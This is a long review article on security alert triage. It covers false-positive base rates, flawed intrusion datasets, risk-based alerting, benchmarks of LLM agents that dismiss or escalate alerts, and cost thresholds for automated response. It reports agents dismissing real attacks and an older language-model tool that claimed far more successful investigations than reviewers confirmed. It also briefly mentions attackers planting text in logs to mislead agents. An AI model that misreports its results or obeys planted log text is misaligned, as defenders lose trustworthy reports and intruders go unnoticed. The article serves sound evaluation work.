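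Laboratory tests can hide this gap because researchers seldom have a real company's logs, and many use public datasets instead. One of the most popular, CIC-IDS2017 from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, has serious faults. A survey, *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), lists duplicated packets, incoherent timestamps, wrong labels and wrongly assembled flow records in this dataset and its 2018 successor. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) adds that the attacks and the harmless traffic are unrealistically far apart in time, so a model might learn when the attacks happened instead of what they look like. According to that review, such flaws are associated with poor performance in real networks.

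Other researchers have released corrected versions, but correcting the labels does not make attacks as rare as they are in practice. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) starts from a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017 and also removes duplicates and flows with contradictory labels. Attacks make up 16% of the remaining 1.7 million flows. The test set contains 40,000 harmless flows and 14,642 attack flows, so 27% of its flows are attacks. On this test set, the detector from the worked example, with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, would raise about 13,178 true alerts and 40 false ones. Its precision would be 99.7%, compared with 0.09% at the company.

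A test of this size also cannot confirm that a detector is good enough. Even if the detector raised no false alerts on 40,000 harmless flows, its real false positive rate could still be as high as about 1 in 13,000, by the usual 95% confidence limit. At 10 million events a day, that would mean about 750 false alerts daily.

A detector can also have high overall recall while missing every attack of a rare type. About 95% of the attack flows in the cleaned dataset come from denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic. Only 104 flows are attacks on web applications, and 32 of these are in the test set. A detector could miss all 32 and still have an overall recall of 99.8%.

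Datasets about people have a similar weakness. Many studies of employees who misuse their access rely on the synthetic CERT dataset. Kantchelian and colleagues object that its creators generated harmless behaviour by random sampling, which makes the simulated staff far more predictable than real ones. Even on this easier data, they note, false positive rates are often around 1%, which would produce 100,000 false alerts a day at the example company.

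Poor data is one of several flaws that can make a model's results look better than they are. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, defined ten pitfalls and checked 30 papers from the field's four leading conferences for them. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third helped settle disagreements. Every paper had at least three of the pitfalls. In 90% of the papers, the data at least partly failed to represent the real problem. In 73%, the model used information it would not have in practice, for example because the researchers had mixed past and future data. More than half relied on laboratory tests without properly discussing the practical limits of those tests.

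Arp and colleagues also showed how much such mistakes can matter in software that detects malicious Android apps. They first trained it on harmless apps from Google's store and malicious ones from Chinese app stores, a mixture that can easily arise when researchers sample from a large public archive. The web address of Google's store became one of the software's five strongest signs that an app was harmless. When the malicious apps came from Google's store as well, recall fell from 96% to 85%. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, so a reader who looked at accuracy alone would hardly have noticed the problem.

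Researchers have been slow to act on the warnings. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still lists all ten pitfalls and advises researchers to read Arp and colleagues' paper before designing an experiment. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI for screening alerts and found that only a small minority had evidence from a working SOC. Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors of hijacked AI agents and found that they did no better than chance on a second collection of sessions, which suggests that newer work has the same problem.

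### What "99% false positives" means

The analyst who gave Alahmadi and colleagues the 99% estimate added, "but we still have to look at them". Five of the seven SOCs in the study monitored other organisations' networks, and five were in the UK. The researchers recruited interviewees through senior managers they already had contact with, so the sample cannot show how common false alerts are across the industry.

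In their separate survey of 20 practitioners, 14 likewise agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and two disagreed. The reported proportion of real threats varied widely. One respondent said 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, while another said 50 in 200.

Kokulu and colleagues interviewed 18 SOC staff and found, to many researchers' surprise, that they did not consider false positives a major problem. Alahmadi and colleagues' later interviews help to explain this, because they showed that analysts often use "false positive" only for a tool's mistakes and regard benign triggers (correct alerts on legitimate activity) as noise. Two analysts could therefore disagree about whether the same queue was full of false positives.

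The difference determines what can fix the problem. Some database-attack signatures match the words "select" and "from", which also appear in ordinary English text. An alert on such text is an error that a better-written rule or a better-trained model could avoid. But if a company scans its own servers for weaknesses and this sets off a scanning alert, the detection is correct. An intruder's scan might leave exactly the same traces, so no amount of training on those logs would separate the two. The software also needs information about who owns the scanner.

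Harmless events that look like attacks limit how low the false positive rate can go for any model without the context to tell them apart. If 1 in 10,000 harmless events looks identical to an attack, a model that catches those attacks will have a false positive rate of at least 1 in 10,000, however sophisticated it is.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues measured how common benign triggers were at the SOC of the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. They analysed 115.6 million network alerts from April 2018 to July 2022 and compared them with the SOC's own reports on successful attacks. About 49% of the alerts were benign triggers, and at least 27% came from failed attacks. Only 0.01% were connected to a successful attack.

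Precision depends on whether failed attacks count as true positives. At least 27% of this SOC's alerts were true if any attempted attack counts, but 0.01% were if the attack must succeed. The first figure better measures the performance of the detection software, which correctly recognised hostile activity, and the second better reflects the workload of an analyst looking for a break-in.

Even 0.01% may be too favourable, because one attack can cause many alerts. In November 2021, an intruder broke into a database server and used it to attack other machines. This produced about 1,100 alerts, 1,069 of them from a single burst of login attempts. The whole period included only 11 successful attacks.

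This count comes from one research centre with an unusually open network, so a bank or a factory could have a very different mix. But because it is based on four years of real logs, it is much better evidence than an analyst's estimate of 99%.

### Volume and fatigue

The Illinois SOC had nine members and received between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day. If all nine had spent eight hours a day only reviewing these alerts, they would have had about 11 seconds per alert on the quietest days and two on the busiest. Since 2020, software has automatically blocked the source of some alerts. The SOC also received alerts from other tools, which Yang and colleagues could not access.

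More recently, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) recorded a week of alerts from one detection tool on 44 servers at a company that provides business software (*Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*). The tool raised 15,060 alerts, of which 1,866 came from an attack the researchers had staged. The other 13,200 or so were false, and they came from only one of the company's security tools. Six rules produced all the false alerts, so fixing a single rule could remove thousands of them.

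When there are more alerts than analysts can review, some go unread. Ndichu and colleagues call the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision the uninvestigated rate. If the company in the worked example can review 500 of its 10,009 daily alerts, its uninvestigated rate is 95%. If its analysts pick those 500 at random, they will find a true alert about once every two days, although the software flags nine attacks every day.

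Ndichu and colleagues cite industry reports of heavy alert volumes and growing backlogs, but vendors write much of the popular material on this subject. *How to reduce false positives across your detection stack*, a guide from the detection software vendor Vectra AI, repeats the 99% figure but notes that it is one participant's perception and not a measured rate.

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from reviewing many alerts when few are true. Axelsson expected that staff would learn to ignore every alarm if precision was low, even when there were few enough to investigate. He mentions old security lore that the best time to get past a burglar alarm is during the day, when the guards are used to hearing it go off for no reason.

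According to Ndichu and colleagues, overloaded analysts cope by suppressing whole categories of alerts, skimming the queue for high severity ratings or trusting the tool's rating too much. In Alahmadi and colleagues' survey, 47% of respondents said they processed alerts by severity. These habits are plausible responses to overload, but the evidence that fatigue makes analysts less accurate comes largely from interviews and practitioners' reports. That evidence is stronger support for the view that false alerts wear analysts down than for any estimate of how many attacks they miss as a result.

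Some pressure to pass on weak alerts comes from the business. An engineer at a firm that monitors customers' networks told Alahmadi and colleagues that most analysts are afraid not to report something, so they raise many alarms to be safe. Fatigue cannot explain every missed attack, because at the Illinois SOC the network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks.

### Who gets flagged wrongly

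A company-wide false positive rate can hide large differences between people. In the download model, the median is 35 files a day and the alert threshold is 286. An employee with the spread assumed earlier (0.7 on the log scale) crosses that threshold about once in 740 days. A colleague with the same median but more uneven work, giving a spread of 1.0, crosses it about once in 56 days. If 1% of staff work like the colleague, the company-wide rate rises only from 0.135% to 0.15%, which nobody is likely to notice.

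An alert about the colleague is also weaker evidence. If both employees are equally likely to have their accounts stolen, and a thief would trigger the alert equally often on either account, an alert about the colleague is only about a thirteenth as likely to be true as one about the other employee. An analyst who treats the two alerts alike will wrongly suspect the colleague far more often.

The way baselines work suggests who else is at risk:

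- **Night workers** can look normal against their own history but unusual against colleagues or the whole organisation.
- **Travellers** trigger location alerts, especially if they visit a country too rarely for the baseline to remember it.
- **People who change role** start using unfamiliar files and systems while the model still expects their old routine.
- **New staff** could go either way. Skyhigh's product raises no anomalies about them at first, while Lin's filter keeps first-time access alerts that it might suppress for others.
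- **Users of assistive technology** may look automated to software that checks mouse movement or typing rhythm. Somebody who navigates with a screen reader may never move the mouse, and dictation software can enter a whole paragraph at once.

This is an inference from how the models work. None of the evaluations described here reports false positive rates for these groups. Canale's test of how organisational changes affect false positives comes closest, but it gives only a total for the whole company.

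The data often makes it impossible to compare false alerts between groups of users. Uetz and colleagues could not group alerts by user because most alerts in their datasets had no username, and Yang and colleagues' logs identified machines by IP address. A company that can link alerts to staff records could count false alerts per 100 working days by shift, length of service and recent travel. Counting them by use of assistive technology would be harder, since a security team usually has no record of who uses it, and staff may not want it to have one.

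### Fewer alerts, or a better order

The simplest remedy is to improve the rules that produce the most unnecessary alerts. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) proposes design principles for network detection rules and reports that applying them at a SOC reduced workload while maintaining coverage. Vectra AI recommends adding information about the user and device before an alert fires, which addresses benign triggers. It also recommends rebuilding baselines after major changes such as a migration.

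Another approach combines weak signals. Roelofs et al. (2024) tested a model that does this at an organisation with more than 50,000 staff. It found all 592 known attacks and raised two false positives, a precision of 99.7%. The test counted only known attacks, so it does not show whether the model missed others that nobody discovered.

Risk-based alerting also combines signals, but with simple rules that need no training data. Practitioners proposed it in 2018, and the SIEM vendor Splunk helped popularise it. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic might each be too ordinary to investigate, but all three on one computer within a day could mean that malware has arrived and is sending data out. The usual version adds up the risk for each user or computer and notifies an analyst when the total passes a threshold, much like the running score in Canale's simulation.

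Companies have reported large benefits. One said that its "true positive rate", by which it probably meant precision, had risen from 7% to 33%. Uetz and colleagues set out to test the method systematically. They used it to rank alerts instead of choosing a threshold, so that analysts could work down the list until they ran out of time.

They tested five hypotheses about what makes an alert more likely to be true, on eight datasets of 170 to 23,116 alerts each. They measured the rankings by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen true alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores 0.5.

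| What raises an alert's rank | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| The rule's author gave it a high severity | 0.72 |
| Many alerts on the same machine within a minute | 0.81 |
| Different types of alert on the same machine within an hour | 0.87 |
| A type of alert that is rare within a day | 0.48 |
| Irregular timing within a day | 0.57 |
| All five, weighted and combined | 0.92 |

Severity, which many analysts rely on, did no better or barely better than chance on three of the eight datasets. Rarity did slightly worse than chance on average, even though the field often treats unusual events as suspicious. It scored 0.99 on a dataset where the attack caused only 44 of 9,186 alerts, but close to zero where a noisy attack's alerts were common, making up a third of the total. Yang and colleagues, however, found that rare alert patterns could help isolate true attacks at the Illinois SOC. Whether rarity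 helps or harms seems to depend on the network.

AUROC does not depend on how many false alerts there are, so a model can have a high AUROC even when most of its top-ranked alerts are false. In the worked example, with 10,000 false alerts a day, an AUROC of 0.92 would leave an average of 800 false alerts ranked above each true one. Ranking by severity, which has an AUROC of 0.72, would leave 2,800. The improvement is large, but 800 is still more than the 500 alerts the company's analysts can read.

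The same thing happened in the study's own data. On the dataset with 44 true alerts, the combined method had an AUROC of 0.99 and placed 43 of them in the top 10%, while ranking by severity placed about 29 there. But the top 10% contained about 919 alerts, so roughly 95% of the alerts an analyst would read there were still false. On another dataset, where 51 of 1,819 alerts were true, the top 10% contained 50 of the 51, so about 27% of the alerts in it were true.

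Missing one alert may not matter much, since the true alerts in each dataset came from a single staged attack and an analyst needs to notice only one or two of them. The method is less helpful against a quiet attacker, such as a thief whose 03:00 sign-in causes only one alert, because a lone alert gains no points for accumulation or variety. Uetz and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could also space out their steps, although a single step often triggers several rules at once.

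Timing is a more serious limitation for a SOC that needs to react quickly. The score of 0.92 depends on alerts that arrive after the one being ranked, so with a one-hour window the analyst has to wait 30 minutes. When the method used only earlier alerts, the mean score fell to 0.75, hardly better than severity alone. Uetz and colleagues call this drop manageable, but on one dataset the score fell from 1.00 to 0.60.

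The datasets are also easier than they might seem. Only one contains ordinary activity from a real company, though the method did very well on it. To avoid tuning the weights on the test data, the researchers tested each dataset with weights averaged from the other seven. This is good practice, but six of the eight datasets come in pairs that cover the same scenario recorded with different tools, so the test dataset did not always come from a new environment.

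Attacks were also far more common than in most SOCs, causing between 1% and 98% of the alerts. The researchers left out another set of about 130,000 alerts because only two were true, too few for stable scores. Leaving it out was statistically sound, but it removed the set most like the alerts at the Illinois SOC, where 0.01% were connected to successful attacks.

The practical case for risk-based alerting is still strong because it is easy to explain and an ordinary desktop computer could rank more than 400 alerts a second. Uetz and colleagues argue that more expensive methods, including those that use large language models, should have to outperform it before anyone pays for them. They did not test whether it makes analysts less tired, and they note that some analysts may distrust the ranking and read the low-ranked alerts anyway. If analysts do trust it and stop after the top 10%, the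 software has in effect dismissed the other 90%.

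## Can AI agents decide which alerts to dismiss?

A ranking leaves low-ranked alerts in a list where an analyst can still find them, but an AI agent can investigate each alert and close those it judges harmless. In the two most detailed benchmarks of 2026, agents missed between 3% and 70% of attacks, depending on their design and the test. Vendors already sell agents that close most alerts by themselves, but there is very little public evidence on how many attacks they dismiss in a working SOC.

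### How an agent triages an alert

In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps in a Security Operations Center*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou show how their agent investigated a real alert at a university. A signature had matched traffic to an internet domain linked to a known backdoor, a program that gives an intruder hidden access. The agent took six steps:

1. It searched the logs for the traffic that had set off the alert.
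2. It looked up the domain on VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from many security products. Of 95 products, 17 flagged the domain.
3. It searched a second log system for the internal address of the machine involved.
4. It checked which device had held that address at the time.
5. It looked up the device's owner in the staff directory.
6. It reported that the device was probably compromised and recommended isolating it.

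The language model writes a request for each of these searches, and ordinary software carries it out. The result is added to the text the model reads before choosing its next step, so a search the model never requests cannot affect the verdict.

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2025), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, tested how much searching the logs helps models judge an alert. They invented an alert that contained only the words "Suspicious behaviour" and paired it with half an hour of logs, either with or without an attack. Four models judged each version 100 times. With only the alert and a short summary of the logs, no model recognised the attack. With searches, they recognised it in 81% to 100% of runs. The models could also answer "uncertain", and GPT-5-mini did so in all 100 runs on the harmless logs, which is safe but saves analysts no work.

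An agent that escalates a harmless alert wastes some of an analyst's time. Dismissing an alert about a real attack is more dangerous because analysts may never look at it again, which leaves the intruder free to continue.

### Five designs on the same alerts

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) built the ALERT-BENCH benchmark. They replayed four days of recorded logs, which included a multi-stage attack, through a working SIEM. Each agent received one alert at a time, with no supporting evidence, and had to decide what to search for. Of the 1,247 alerts in the sample, 225 were related to the attack.

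The researchers compared five common designs, all using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. Some of the counts below are calculated from the rates and totals they report.

| Design | How it reaches a verdict | Attacks missed, of 225 | False alarms, of 1,022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
| ReAct | Chooses each of up to five searches after reading the last result | 116 (51.6%) | 15 |
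| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) | 3 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 115 (51.1%) | 65 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers questions to check its verdict | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |

More computation did not help. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text per alert as Direct-Prompt and missed 67 more attacks.

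The designs often missed different attacks, and only 26 of the 225 attack alerts were missed by all five. A SOC could therefore run all five and escalate any alert that at least one flagged. That would catch the other 199 attack alerts, but analysts would have to read 342 alerts, 27% of the total.

### Why the agents dismissed attacks

The agents often treated empty search results as evidence of safety. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. But a search can come back empty because it covers the wrong hour or looks for "src_ip" in logs that use "sourceAddress".

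Across the five designs, 1,148 investigations found no records and ended in dismissal. Of these dismissals, 937 (82%) were correct. But 82% of all alerts in the sample were harmless, so finding no records provided almost no evidence that an alert was harmless.

Self-review also made the results worse. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 wrong. Chain-of-Verification changed 157, correcting 25 and making 132 wrong. Self-Refine mostly added false alarms, which rose from 8 to 65, while missed attacks rose only from 109 to 115. Chain-of-Verification was more dangerous because it raised missed attacks from 104 to 158. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the agent had found no new records and only reinterpreted those it already had.

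The agents did not require stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate one. They made about the same number of searches before either decision, and four of the five designs found fewer records before dismissing an alert. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation.

### A challenger and a judge

Tsegai and colleagues designed a system called AIDA to address these failures. It divides the work between four components:

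- **The Strategist** chooses the searches and commits to a verdict.
- **The Executor**, which is ordinary software, runs the searches and records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed.
- **The Adversary** checks the verdict against the evidence without seeing the Strategist's private reasoning.
- **The Judge** makes the final decision or orders another round of searches.

The Judge needs concrete evidence of an attack to escalate an alert. It can dismiss an alert only if there is evidence of a harmless explanation or the investigation is complete enough to justify closing it.

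In one case, the Strategist saw seven successful logins to a mail account within three minutes and proposed escalating the alert. The Adversary objected that the logins all came from one internal address, there were no failed attempts, and a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

On the same 1,247 alerts and with the same model, AIDA missed 7 attacks (3.1%). It escalated 230 alerts (18.4%), 12 of which were false alarms. It averaged 4.8 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. Each investigation took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents.

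The debate between the components does not seem to explain why AIDA caught more attacks. The Judge correctly overturned 31 of the Strategist's verdicts, but all 31 were false alarms, so it never caught an attack that the Strategist would have dismissed. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the Strategist alone caught 50, as many as the full system, while processing less than a fifth as much text. The other components reduced false alarms from five to one.

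The Strategist's instructions are a likelier explanation. It is told that dismissal is the higher-stakes decision, that it should try other searches when one comes back empty, and that in a scanning attack the alert's own text may be the only sign of trouble. Tsegai and colleagues list the alerts, model and search tools among the things all designs shared, but not this advice. They also adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same scenario. A simpler agent with the same advice might have done nearly as well.

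### How hard was the test?

Two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A filter that escalated everything from those two rules and dismissed the rest would have missed five attacks and raised no false alarms, doing better than AIDA on both measures. A SOC could not rely on such a filter elsewhere, but its success here shows that the agents rarely faced the main difficulty with benign triggers, which is separating an attack from harmless activity that triggered the same rule.

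The other five attack alerts came from scans of network services and from an attempt to gain administrator rights. AIDA missed four of them. Five alerts are too few to estimate a miss rate, but it matters which kinds of alert are missed. The 220 web alerts came from noisy early probing, and an analyst who saw only a few of them would know that something was wrong. An intruder gaining administrator rights may cause only one or two alerts.

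AIDA missed seven attacks. Three of these misses were probably unavoidable, because the logs also contained harmless lines that differed from the attacks only in timestamp and process number.

Tsegai and colleagues also tested AIDA, with unchanged instructions, on a second scenario from the same collection of logs. AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms among 317 harmless ones. This suggests it can succeed beyond the first scenario, but with only 20 attack alerts, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 24%.

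The choice of model also matters. AIDA did equally well with Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, but caught only 5 of 54 attack alerts with Llama 3.1 8B. Models much stronger than GPT-4.1 now exist, and the five simpler designs might miss fewer attacks with one of them.

### SIR-Bench

Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026), in *SIR-Bench*, report a much better result for a single agent. The researchers work at Amazon Web Services and tested their own system. They replayed 129 patterns from past security cases in controlled cloud environments and used a language model to create variations. This produced 794 cases, 475 of them attacks and 319 harmless.

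The agent missed 14 of the 475 attacks (2.9%) and raised false alarms in 85 of the 319 harmless cases (27%). The results by attack type imply about 100 false alarms instead of 85, and the paper does not explain the difference. The agent did worst on harmless cases that resembled malicious programs running on a server, wrongly flagging about half of them. The logs recorded cloud commands but not what happened inside each server, so the agent often lacked the evidence it needed.

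Begimher and colleagues write that human analysts typically detect 85% to 90% of attacks and correctly reject 70% to 80% of false alarms. These are loose ranges from unspecified "SOC operational data", and no analyst worked through the benchmark's cases, so they allow only a rough comparison with the agent. On that comparison, the agent appears to detect more attacks than people do and reject a similar share of false alarms. The real human detection rate could be lower than reported, because operational data omits attacks that analysts dismissed and nobody later discovered.

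Several differences help to explain why this agent missed 2.9% of attacks while the five designs in ALERT-BENCH missed 40% or more:

- **Willingness to escalate.** The SIR-Bench agent flagged 27% of harmless cases. Direct-Prompt flagged 0.1%.
- **Available evidence.** The makers of SIR-Bench rejected variations that left too few traces to investigate. In ALERT-BENCH, an alert could be a single web error among thousands of log lines.
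- **The model.** Begimher and colleagues used an unnamed "frontier" model, which may have been stronger than GPT-4.1.

A third benchmark suggests that much of the difficulty is in finding the evidence. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) gave models alerts and the relevant recordings of network traffic. On 50 true and 50 false alerts, GPT-5 missed two attacks and raised no false alarms, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet missed no attacks and raised four false alarms. These models are also newer than GPT-4.1, so the better results can't be attributed to the supplied evidence alone.

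The balance between the two errors matters more when attacks are rare. The company in the earlier example receives 9 true and 10,000 false alerts a day, and its analysts can read 500. If the benchmark error rates held there, each agent would pass on the following:

| Agent | True alerts passed on, of 9 | False alerts passed on, of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 5.4 | 10 |
| AIDA | 8.7 | 117 |
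| SIR-Bench agent | 8.7 | 2,665 |

The SIR-Bench agent would leave analysts with more than five times as many alerts as they can read. Direct-Prompt would dismiss more than three true alerts a day, but without an agent, analysts picking alerts at random find only one true alert every two days. Even a poor agent can therefore be an improvement where most alerts go unread, though it would make things worse at a SOC that reads them all.

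### Evidence from working SOCs

Only a few results from 2026 come from real alerts, and they measure different things. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) tested an agent on past alerts from a large company's SOC. For each of four types of alert, the agent studied 100 earlier alerts and the analysts' verdicts, then wrote its own triage guide. The system accepted a guide only if it caught every attack among those 100 alerts. The researchers then tested each guide on 150 later alerts of the same type.

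The agent caught every later attack for three of the four types. For the fourth, suspicious programs running on a computer, it missed about 12 of 60, so a perfect record on past alerts did not guarantee one on later alerts. Caution also made the agent less useful, because it dismissed only about a third of the harmless phishing alerts.

This test used the analysts' own verdicts as the correct answers. If an analyst had wrongly dismissed an attack, the agent would have scored a correct answer by dismissing it too.

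*SherAgent* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has processed 53,849 alerts in live use at a large internet company. Reviewers checked ten cases a day, 980 in total, and judged more than 96% successful. Success meant tracing an attack back to its origin, so the figure does not measure how well the agent would decide which alerts to dismiss. The company's older language-model tool gives reason for caution, because reviewers confirmed only 64.7% of its investigations as successful, far below the rate the tool had reported.

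Vendors make stronger claims with less evidence. UnderDefense's *AI SOC in 500 Real Incidents* (2026) claims that its system automatically closes more than 95% of investigations. That figure measures how much work the system removes, and an agent that dismissed every alert would score 100%. SiliconANGLE's *Alert Zero and the AI-powered SOC* (2026) reports that the software company Elastic wants only validated, real threats to reach analysts. The preview Elastic released in November is more modest. Its agents investigate alerts and propose responses, according to Daws's *Elastic launches AlertZero AI workers for SoC teams* (2026).

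Adoption figures do not establish whether AI agents can decide which alerts to dismiss. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), a survey published by the vendor Prophet Security, reports that 40% of 250 respondents already use AI in their security operations centre (SOC), but that 46% of the teams that built their own tools have scrapped or replaced them. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), a study of an agent that drafts reports while analysts make the decisions, found little documentation of commercial agents beyond marketing material.

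Some vendors use analysts' corrections to improve their agents. In Elastic's example, an agent calls an alert suspicious, an analyst later closes it as a false positive, and the agent reads the analyst's notes before judging similar alerts. This could reduce false alarms, but if analysts review only escalated alerts, they will never correct a wrong dismissal. Their feedback would then lead the agent to dismiss more alerts.

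Attackers can also plant text in logs to mislead an agent, a risk that Eilertsen and colleagues acknowledge but do not test.

Chen and colleagues propose checking a sample of the alerts an agent has closed, but random checks reveal little when attacks are rare. At the example company, an agent with AIDA's error rates would dismiss about one true alert every four days, along with some 35,000 harmless ones. A reviewer who read ten closed alerts a day would find such a mistake about once in ten years. Even with Direct-Prompt, which would dismiss more than three true alerts a day, the reviewer would take about nine months on average to find the first one. A company would learn much more by staging attacks, as Google did to test Facade, and counting how many of the resulting alerts the agent closes.

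## When should software act before a person has looked?

Software should act without waiting for a person when the expected damage it would prevent is greater than the expected disruption from false alarms. This depends on the action as much as on the alert. Asking for a second login factor delays an innocent employee by a few seconds, while shutting down a payment service can stop a company's sales.

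### From a login prompt to a shutdown

The table lists common responses, roughly from mild to severe.

| Response | Typical speed | Whom a mistake disrupts | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a second login factor | Seconds | One person, briefly, unless their phone is at home | Nothing to reverse |
| End a session | Seconds, or up to an hour if an application accepts old sign-in tokens until they expire | One person, who may lose unsaved work | The person signs in again |
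| Block a network address | Seconds | Everyone who shares the address | Quick, once somebody works out why users cannot connect |
| Isolate a computer | Seconds to minutes | Its user, or everyone who relies on it if it is a server | Quick, if the security software can still reach the machine |
| Disable an account | Seconds to minutes | One person in every application, or any program that uses the account | Quick, but the person may have no email or chat with which to ask |
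| Shut down a service | Seconds to minutes | All its users and customers | Minutes to hours, and lost sales may not come back |

The order can change with the circumstances. Blocking a home IP address affects one household, but thousands of a mobile operator's customers may share a single address. Disabling the account that runs a company's invoicing program in effect shuts down that service.

The severity of an action is also a poor guide to its effectiveness. If a thief has the employee's password, ending the 03:00 session achieves little because the thief can sign in again, but asking for a second factor may stop him.

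People may also undo a response without being asked. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes a test on a practice network in which the defending software turned machines off and the users turned them back on.

### A threshold for acting at once

Let p be the probability that an alert is true, D the extra damage an attacker does while the response waits for a person, and C the cost of wrongly acting. Waiting has an expected cost of pD, because the damage occurs only if the attack is real. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, because the action is a mistake only if the alert is false. A correct action disrupts people too, but a person would have ordered it anyway. Software should therefore act at once if

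pD > (1 − p)C

which is the same as

p > C / (C + D)

Suppose that wrongly isolating a laptop costs $500 in lost work, and that an attacker left on it until morning would do $50,000 of damage. Isolating it before a person has looked then has the lower expected cost if the probability of a real attack is above 500 / 50,500, or about 1%. For a payment server, suppose a wrongful shutdown costs $1 million and waiting for a person during a real attack would cost $500,000. The threshold is then 1,000,000 / 1,500,000, or about 67%.

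The chance that a raw alert is true is often below even the 1% threshold for isolating a laptop. In the earlier example of a company with nine true and 10,000 false alerts a day, only 0.09% were true. If each alert concerned a different laptop, isolating them all would cost $5 million a day and prevent $450,000 of damage.

Screening the alerts first changes the result. If the screening had the error rates of AIDA, the triage system from the ALERT-BENCH study, about 8.7 true and 117 false alerts a day would remain. Isolating those laptops would cost $58,500 and prevent $435,000 of damage, although the company would isolate about 13 harmless laptops for every compromised one.

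D also depends on how soon a person would look. If the $50,000 builds up evenly over eight hours and an analyst would look within ten minutes, immediate action by the software saves only about $1,000. With C still at $500, the threshold rises from 1% to about 32%. An analyst on duty would also end a wrongful isolation sooner, which lowers C and partly offsets this rise. Ransomware, which encrypts files and demands payment for the key, can do most of its damage in the first minutes, so even a short wait may be expensive.

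The rule compares one action with waiting, but usually several actions are possible. Suppose blocking one suspicious address would prevent $300,000 of the damage to the payment server and cost $5,000 if wrong. The threshold for the block is then under 2%. At a probability of 20%, software should block the address at once and leave the shutdown to a person.

Having the block available also raises the threshold for a shutdown. Compared with the block, a shutdown would prevent another $200,000 of damage if the attack is real but cost another $995,000 if it is not. A shutdown is therefore the better choice only when p exceeds 995 / 1,195, or about 83%, rather than the 67% that would apply without the block.

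### Putting a price on mistakes

*Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response* (Lee, Fan and colleagues, 2002) argued that designers should judge a detector by its total cost, not by accuracy alone. The paper gave each type of attack a damage cost and a response cost, in relative points. An attack that gains full administrator rights through a local login had a base damage cost of 100 and a response cost of 40, so it was worth responding to. A quick scan for weaknesses had a damage cost of 2 and a response cost of 5, so the software should only log it.

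Lee and colleagues multiplied these figures by the importance of the target, from 1 for a Windows workstation to 5 for a firewall. They also added a penalty for treating a legitimate user as an intruder. They suggested that if software cuts off a harmless connection, the penalty could equal the damage from a denial-of-service attack on the same machine. For a web server that would be 120 points, more than twice the damage of a break-in to an ordinary account on a Windows workstation.

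In Lee and colleagues' model, the software responds whenever the reported attack would cost more than the response, however doubtful the report is. The threshold rule improves on this by using p to account for that doubt. But Lee and colleagues warned that expressing every factor in dollars and probabilities usually gives misleading results, and a recent attempt supports their warning.

Hossain and Calboreanu (2026), in *From Reconnaissance to Response*, applied a rule of this kind to the 2023 attack on the casino company MGM Resorts. They put the cost of containment at $15 million, the expected loss at $92.58 million and the attacker's chance of success at 73.9%. Software would then isolate the network once the probability of an attack passed about 22%:

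15 / (0.739 × 92.58) ≈ 0.22

However, the loss figure is an expected loss over a year, while the decision depends on the extra damage done during one delay. MGM's losses also came largely from its own response. Hossain and Calboreanu report that the company cut off its servers by hand, which disrupted reservations, room keys and slot machines. The model's figure for attack damage therefore includes the cost of a drastic defence. If a wrongful shutdown costs as much as the damage it is meant to prevent, the threshold for acting is 50%.

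Whoever sets the threshold may not bear the full cost of a mistake. Suppose the security team answers for every break-in but bears only a tenth of the $1 million that a wrongful payment shutdown costs the sales department and its customers. The best threshold for the team is then 100,000 / 600,000, or about 17%, while the best one for the company is 67%. A team that is blamed for every outage but seldom for a slow response will have the opposite bias and wait too long.

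### Turning a score into a probability

The rule needs a calibrated probability. If software is calibrated, about 20% of the alerts to which it gives a probability of 20% are true. Anomaly scores are not guaranteed to be calibrated, and neither is the confidence that a language model states. The small triage models that Canale trained stated a confidence of 0.9 on every answer, right or wrong. In a simulation of automatic containment, Canale allowed software to act only when a model's confidence was at least 95%, and about 9% of its actions (1.3 of 14 a day) were still against harmless activity.

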